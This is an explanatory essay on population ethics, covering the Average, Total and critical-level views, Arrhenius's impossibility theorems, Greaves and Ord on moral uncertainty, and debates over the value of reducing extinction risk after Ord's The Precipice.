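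Ord thinks the strongest objection to judging outcomes by average well-being is Parfit's *Hell Three*. Tyrants make almost everyone's life much worse than nothing, and truthfully promise that if their victims have children, the children will suffer slightly less. Suppose a generation of 1,000 people has a well-being of −100 each, and the next 1,000 would have −99 each. Creating the new generation raises the average to −99.5, but it adds 1,000 lives of misery and lowers the total from −100,000 to −199,000.

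Ord says he knows of no philosopher who still advocates the Average View, though he believes some economists use it. Caviola and colleagues found that people in their studies were less opposed to it. Participants judged it better to add suffering people to an already miserable world if this raised average wellbeing. Prompting them to reflect strengthened their preference for higher total wellbeing, which suggests that their first answers were partly quick reactions to the average.

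Budolfson and Spears also argue that the Average View does not escape the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose 100 people already exist with a well-being of −100 each, and we can add either 10 people at 100 or 900 people at 1. The Average View favours adding the 900, because they would raise the average to about −9, while the 10 would raise it only to about −82. The Total View favours the 10, because they add 1,000 units of well-being instead of 900. Parfit's original version did not include people who already exist, so his defenders could call this a different problem. But the example shows that the Average View can also let many barely happy lives outweigh a few excellent ones.

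### Critical levels

A *critical-level view* sets a threshold, α, and holds that an extra life improves the world only if its well-being is above that threshold. The value of a population is

(average well-being − α) × number of people

The Total View is the special case in which α is 0. If α is 10, a life at 75 adds 65 to the value of the world and a life at 5 subtracts 5. Broome's conclusion that there is at most one neutral level fits this kind of theory.

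A positive threshold blocks Huemer's argument at its first step. If the threshold α is 10, population A has a value of 90 million and A+ has a value of −800 million, because each of the 99 million new people counts for −9. On this view, Parfit's enormous population of barely worthwhile lives is also worse than no population at all.

But a positive threshold can make it better to add miserable lives than good ones. With α still at 10, one person at −20 counts for −30, while ten people at 5, all with lives worth living, count for −50. Philosophers call this the *Sadistic Conclusion*. The name is a little unfair here, because the theory implies that either addition is worse than adding nobody. Even so, it is hard to accept that adding ten worthwhile lives is worse than adding one life of suffering.

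The Average View has the same flaw. If 100 people have a well-being of 80, adding one person at −20 lowers the average to about 79, while adding ten people at 60 lowers it to about 78.

Greaves explains why every choice of the threshold α has unwelcome implications. A higher threshold counts more good lives as losses. With a lower one, a vast number of people just above the threshold can still outweigh a smaller number of very happy people. When α is 10, for example, a population of just over 900 billion people at welfare level 11 is better than one of 10 billion at level 100.

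### Why no theory satisfies everyone

Gustaf Arrhenius, a Swedish philosopher, proved in 2000 that no ranking of populations can meet every condition on a short list, although each condition looks reasonable on its own. This *impossibility theorem* means that these problems are not just a failure to find the right formula. Greaves describes several such theorems, whose conditions include avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion, avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion, and not treating equality as bad.

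Theodore Sider's *geometrism*, which he did not propose as a serious theory, avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but can favor inequality. It gives the most weight to the happiest person and less to each person below, so even endless numbers of barely worthwhile lives add up to only a limited amount. It also never counts adding a good life as a loss. But if Jim has a well-being of 100 and Bob has 20, geometrism counts moving 40 from Jim to Bob as a change for the worse, even though it would make them equal at 60.

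The theorems do not show which condition to give up. All of them assume that we must avoid the Repugnant Conclusion or something close to it. One response is to accept that conclusion, since the Total View meets all the other conditions. Other philosophers argue that some populations are not precisely comparable, or that the ranking of two outcomes may depend on what else is available. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) attempts to avoid both while keeping the standard axioms of population economics. The problem remains if we ask what people ought to choose instead of which outcomes are better, because Arrhenius proved similar results about choice.

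### The 2021 joint statement

In 2021, Ord and 28 other researchers published *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh et al.) in the journal *Utilitas*. They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They neither endorse nor reject the conclusion itself, and they take no position on population policy.

They also disagree about why the statement is true. Some distrust the intuition behind the objection, and some think such vast populations could never exist. Others doubt that the idea of a life "barely worth living" is clear enough to use. Zuber and colleagues say that each of them accepts at least one of the arguments they list, but not who accepts which. So Ord's signature shows that he did not think the Repugnant Conclusion was enough to refute the Total View, but not that he had come to accept that view.

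After Spears (2021) shared the statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, some commenters objected that it was an appeal to authority. One asked how anyone could know there were not 30 equally prominent people who disagreed. Spears replied that the statement takes a substantive position and that collaborative statements are common in other fields. The commenters are right that a list of names does not strengthen the arguments, but it is useful to know that researchers as different as Tännsjö, Broome and Greaves no longer consider this objection decisive.

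### Is it reckless to ignore these lives?

Ord concluded in 2014 that there was no consensus about how to value extra lives, but that leaving them out of an analysis of overpopulation would be "morally reckless". The lack of consensus alone does not show that leaving them out is reckless. If every theory has serious flaws, someone could equally conclude that we know too little to include extra lives.

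But leaving extra lives out has the same effect as valuing them at zero, which is also controversial. Ord is right that zero is not a safe default, because it depends on something like the intuition of neutrality, which faces objections at least as serious as those against the other theories.

"Reckless" is a stronger criticism, because it implies ignoring a real chance of serious loss. Whether the criticism is fair depends partly on how people should act when they are unsure which moral theory is true. Someone who has considered Broome's argument and still accepts neutrality may be mistaken without being reckless. The criticism is fairer against campaigners who call for a billion fewer people without asking whether anything of value would be lost.

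A theory that counts extra lives can also favour a smaller population. With a critical level of 10, for example, adding people with a well-being of 5 makes the outcome worse. An analyst could calculate the results under several theories and see whether they agree. Budolfson and Spears argue that they often do, and that both the Total and Average Views probably favour cutting carbon emissions as fast as politics allows. Agreement on the ideal number of people would be harder to reach. Even in the simple example above, which assumes the same facts about crowding for both views, their ideal populations differ by more than 3 billion people.

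## From the value of extra lives to the loss in extinction

Ord's 2014 chapter compares larger populations with smaller ones and never mentions human extinction. People have to choose policies before philosophers agree on how to value extra lives, and the chapter leaves open how they should do so. That problem matters for extinction too, and Greaves and Ord (2017) used a risk of extinction as one of their examples when they took it up in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*.

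Accepting the Total View does not settle whether today's population is too small. But according to *Population Ethics*, the view's main practical implication is that we should take existential risk very seriously.

### Choosing while the theories disagree

One way to choose under moral uncertainty is to follow the theory in which we have the highest *credence*, or degree of confidence. Greaves and Ord object that if our credence in that theory is only 10%, following it could mean choosing an option that we are 90% sure is much worse.

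They concentrate instead on *expected moral value*. To find it, we multiply each theory's valuation of an option by our credence in that theory, then add the results. People treat ordinary risks in much the same way. The chance that someone will steal an unlocked bicycle today may be below 5%, but owners still lock their bicycles because losing one would be much worse than the trouble of locking it. Similarly, a theory that is probably false can decide a choice if the stakes are much higher under it than under its rivals.

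For example, suppose we can have either 4 people with a well-being of 50 each or 16 people with 25 each. The larger group is 25 points worse on the Average View and 200 points better on the Total View. If we have a credence of one half in each view, the larger group's expected moral value is 87.5 points higher.

### How large numbers favour the Total View

Suppose we add a person with a well-being of 75 to a population of 100 people at 80, without affecting anyone else. The average falls by about 0.05 and the total rises by 75. In a population of 8 billion, the average would fall by less than a billionth of a point, but the total would still rise by 75. So on the Average View, the badness of adding this person approaches zero as the existing population grows.

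This does not show that the world has too few people, because the newcomer in Greaves and Ord's example has no effect on others.

Suppose the present generation can make its lives slightly better by taking some risk of extinction. On the Total View, the potential loss grows without limit as the number of possible future people grows, while a person-affecting view that ignores future people counts only the benefit to the present generation, which stays the same however long the future might be. So if we have any credence at all in the Total View, our choice will depend on that view when the possible future is large enough, an effect Greaves and Ord call *overpowering*.

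Critical-level views also have stakes that grow without limit, and they can be combined with the Total View into a single threshold. A credence of 40% in the Total View and 10% in a view with a threshold of 10 has the same effect as a credence of 50% in a view with a threshold of 2. Extinction would still be a huge loss if future lives averaged well above 2, but if they averaged below 2, a long future would count as bad and the conclusion would reverse.

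Greaves and Ord leave out theories on which we cannot rank some outcomes, because they have very little idea how to include them. Their result therefore does not cover every rival to the Total View.

### Seventy trillion lives

To see whether overpowering could happen in practice, Greaves and Ord suppose that humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion people living in each century. They also suppose that the present generation could reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of its lifetime well-being.

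| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future lives | 7 billion × 10,000 centuries | 70 trillion |
| Expected lives saved | 70 trillion ÷ 100,000 | 700 million |
| Cost to present people | 0.1% of 7 billion lives | Equal to 7 million lives |
| Net gain on the Total View | 700 million − 7 million | 693 million, or 99 times the cost |

On the person-affecting view, the sacrifice is only a loss. The sacrifice therefore has the higher expected moral value if our credence in the Total View is more than about 1% of our credence in the person-affecting view. Greaves and Ord think an honest enquirer should probably have a credence of at least 1% in the Total View or critical-level views. That minimum is right at the threshold here, because someone with a credence of 1% in the Total View and 99% in the person-affecting view would be exactly indifferent.

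The result also depends on the assumption that humanity can expect to last another million years. If it could expect only 10,000 more years, the sacrifice would save 7 million lives in expectation, only as many as it would lose. Greaves and Ord consider a million years conservative, since mammal species typically last one to two million years and the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion. Even a 1% chance of lasting a billion years would add 10 million years to humanity's expected future.

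Settling space would put even more value at stake. Greaves and Ord imagine 100,000 new settlements, each lasting 200,000 years, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. If creating them lowered present people's quality of life by 10% for a century, the net gain on the Total View would be about 100 million times that loss.

### Comparing the theories' scales

These calculations treat a unit of well-being for a living person as equally valuable on both theories. That is natural when one theory counts more people than the other, but harder to justify for the Total and Average Views. In the example with 4 and 16 people, we could multiply all the Average View's values by a million without changing its rankings. The smaller group would then have the higher expected moral value.

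Another method adjusts the scales so that theories with equal credence have equal influence, for instance by making the gap between the best and worst options the same size on every theory. In a choice between two options, this method always selects the one supported by theories with more total credence, so a 1% credence in the Total View would be far too low to decide the choice. Greaves and Ord say that with methods of this kind "all bets are off".

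Ranking populations by expected moral value also leads back to a version of the Repugnant Conclusion. Even if our credence in the Total View and critical-level views is tiny, a large enough population of people just above the combined threshold will have a higher expected moral value than any given population of very happy people.

Greaves and Ord compare this with *Pascal's mugging*, an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you any reward you name. However unlikely this is, a large enough reward would make handing over the wallet the better bet. That seems absurd, so we may need to change how we treat tiny chances of enormous gains. But people should still insure their homes against unlikely fires, and Greaves and Ord think their extinction example is more like insurance.

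They accept that some readers will reject expected moral value altogether, and say they have not argued against that position. Their case for reducing extinction risk is therefore much weaker for anyone who thinks an improbable theory should not decide what we do just because more is at stake if it is true.

### The argument of *The Precipice*

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) gives a broader case that does not depend on this method. He uses Bostrom's term *existential catastrophe* for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or a permanent worldwide tyranny. Ord puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at one in six and, according to the online profile *Toby Ord*, considers artificial intelligence the largest single risk.

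His main argument comes from Parfit. As The New York Review of Books recounts, Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He guessed that most people would think the difference between peace and the first war was greater, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". In a world of 7 billion people, the second war would kill only 70 million more than the first. But those 70 million could have rebuilt civilisation, and all later generations would have descended from them.

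Ord also gives reasons that do not require the Total View. *Ethics of existential risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists his five moral foundations as the future, the present, the past, civilisational virtues and cosmic significance. A catastrophe this century could kill billions of people alive today. It would also end projects that earlier generations handed down, such as the search for knowledge. Ignoring the danger would show that humanity as a whole lacks prudence and patience. And if there are no other moral agents in the universe, extinction would leave nobody to make it better.

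People with very different moral views can accept at least some of these reasons. But only the one about the future relies on counting the trillions of people who might never live, so the others do not show that the loss is as large as the Total View implies.

Ord does not think we need to be certain of our duty to future people before acting on it. If we protect humanity and that duty turns out to be weaker than we thought, we will have wasted some resources, but if we neglect a real duty, we may never be able to repair the damage. He says, as he did in 2014, that it would be reckless to ignore a plausible moral consideration.

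He also answers people who expect the future to be bad overall. He argues that later generations will know more about whether humanity's future is worth having, so we should leave the decision to them. This argument is less persuasive if we doubt they would act on what they learned. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that even if we are sure survival is good, how much priority to give extinction risk may depend on how good it is.

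### Would person-affecting views oppose a collapse?

Ord accepts that on some person-affecting views, extinction is no loss as far as future people are concerned. Ord (2020) returns in *Appendix B* to the problem that lives with negative well-being pose for such views. In the main text, he says that "all but the most implausible" of them still support protecting future generations from an irreversible collapse of civilisation. Since most extinction threats also threaten such a collapse, he thinks the disagreement makes little practical difference.

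Aird (2021), in *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics*, agrees that reducing existential risk should be a priority but finds this argument shaky. He objects that even if a person-affecting view counts the lower quality of life after a collapse, the loss is much smaller than on the Total View. For example, suppose that 10 million people lived in each of the 10,000 centuries after a collapse, with a well-being of 30 instead of 80. The difference adds up to 5 trillion units of well-being. On the Total View, losing a future of 70 trillion people at 80 would be more than a thousand times worse.

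This matters for priorities because existential risks may be harder to reduce than other problems. *Ethics of existential risk* says that someone who thinks these risks are only about as important as other major global issues may no longer see a reason to put them first.

Aird also discusses the *asymmetry principle*, on which adding bad lives makes the world worse but adding good lives does not make it better. If people's lives after a collapse were still worth living, this principle might give no reason to prevent the collapse for their sake. Aird suspects that most of these lives would be neutral or somewhat good. He also doubts that a collapse would last, and thinks humanity might well either recover or die out within thousands of years.

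Ord could reply that the asymmetry principle is one of the "most implausible" views, but as Aird says, that is contestable. Strict presentism and necessitarianism are also a problem for Ord. People in the distant future do not exist yet, and who they are will depend on what we do now, so these theories would not count them after a collapse either. Aird's objections show that population ethics matters more for priorities than Ord's brief reply suggests, but they do not affect Ord's other reasons for preventing a catastrophe.

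### If the danger never passes

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that a high risk of catastrophe can make preventing one less valuable than it seems. He starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord. Each century is worth *v*, every century has the same risk *r* of extinction, and the expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk is one in six every century, the future is worth 5*v*, or five centuries like this one. If we remove all of this century's risk but none of the later risk, we are certain to get this century, worth *v*, followed by the same future as before, worth 5*v*. The total is 6*v*, a gain of only one century. The gain is the same for any constant risk, because a lower risk means a longer future but also leaves less risk to remove.

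This could change the verdict in Greaves and Ord's example. With a constant risk of one in six, surviving this century is worth six centuries in expectation, or 42 billion lives at 7 billion per century. Reducing the risk by 1 in 100,000 would then save only about 420,000 lives in expectation, far fewer than the 7 million lost, so the sacrifice would not be justified even on the Total View.

If later centuries are more valuable, the loss is larger. Removing this century's risk is worth 6*v* if the value of each century grows in proportion to its number, and 66*v* if it grows with the square of that number. Both are still small compared with the value of a million years.

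Ord answers that the present period of danger will be short. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Precipice*, he thinks the present level of risk is unsustainable, so humanity must soon become much safer or destroy itself. Thorstad calls the idea that risk is high now but will soon fall to a low level the *time of perils hypothesis*. The table applies Thorstad's formula to show how many centuries' worth of value we would gain by removing all of this century's risk, if the risk stays at one in six until the dangerous period ends.

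| Length of dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.01% per century |
|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 14 | 1,389 |
| 10 centuries | 4 | 324 |
| 50 centuries | 1 | 1.2 |

Thorstad compares a short dangerous period to a weekend with a 20% chance of dying each day, followed by a long and happy life. It makes sense to do a lot to survive the weekend. If the same danger lasted a year, you would almost certainly die whatever you did today, so you might do better to enjoy the time you had left.

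Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough or soon enough. Ord hopes humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad says Ord gives little detail about how this would happen or how much safer it would make us. Settling other planets would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk at only about 1 in 10,000 this century, and most of the danger comes from human technology. Economic growth might lead richer societies to spend more on safety, but new safety technology can also be dangerous. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids from Earth could also direct them towards it.

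These are good reasons not to assume that the danger will pass, but Ord does not need to be confident that it will. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.01% per century after two dangerous centuries, and that otherwise it stays at one in six forever. Removing this century's risk would still be worth about 140 centuries on average. As Thorstad's argument shows, much of the value of preventing extinction depends on the chance of lasting safety, which nobody can reliably estimate yet.

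### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, accept that more good lives are better and that most of those lives lie in the future. But they question the assumption that the population would recover from any catastrophe short of extinction. Economic models of fertility differ on whether it would.

| What limits births | What happens after half the population dies |
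|---|---|
| Social norms about family size | The population stays half as large as it would have been |
| Natural resources | Survivors have more resources each, so they have more children until the population recovers |
| Parents' income and the cost of their time | Higher wages make children more affordable but time spent on them more costly, so the gap may shrink or grow |

If a war also destroys half of all factories, machines and other capital, the survivors have as much capital per person as before. Wages and fertility then need not change, and the population could stay half as large as it would otherwise have been. If a war destroyed 99% of both people and capital, humanity would lose 99% of its future population. Killing the last 1% would add only 1% of the total loss, whereas Parfit assumed it would add most of it.

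On the Total View, permanently raising the population by 1% could therefore be as valuable as reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point. With 70 trillion future lives at stake, either change is worth 700 billion lives. If natural resources limit the population, permanently expanding those resources would have this kind of effect, which is similar to Ord's 2014 proposal to raise the limits on population.

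Alexandrie and Eden also consider saving lives with bed nets and giving the people saved enough capital to keep the amount per person unchanged, at a total cost of about $45,000 per life. They calculate that this could add about 1,000 times as many future lives per dollar as biosecurity spending would under an earlier estimate. They warn against taking the figure literally, since it requires one model of fertility to hold indefinitely. Even without that figure, if population size has lasting effects, the question Ord asked in 2014 may matter as much for the distant future as extinction does.

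### Could more people raise the risk of extinction?

A larger population now could also make a long future less likely. Greaves said in her 2016 talk that the effect on extinction risk could easily determine whether a supporter of the Total View should want more people or fewer.

She thinks extra people would speed up science more than they would speed up the building of institutions that keep it safe, because institutions take time to build however many people there are.

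Other effects are harder to predict. A larger population could make each person richer or poorer. Richer societies may be better at developing dangerous technologies, while poorer ones may be more likely to fight over resources. Greaves concludes that the difference in speed between science and institutions gives some reason to favour a smaller population, but not a conclusive one on its own.

Suppose a century with twice as many people adds 7 billion lives without making anyone else worse off. If 70 trillion future lives are at stake, the Total View implies that raising extinction risk by more than 1 in 10,000 would outweigh this gain. With Thorstad's constant risk of one in six, only about 42 billion lives are at stake, and the risk would have to rise by about 17 percentage points to outweigh the gain.
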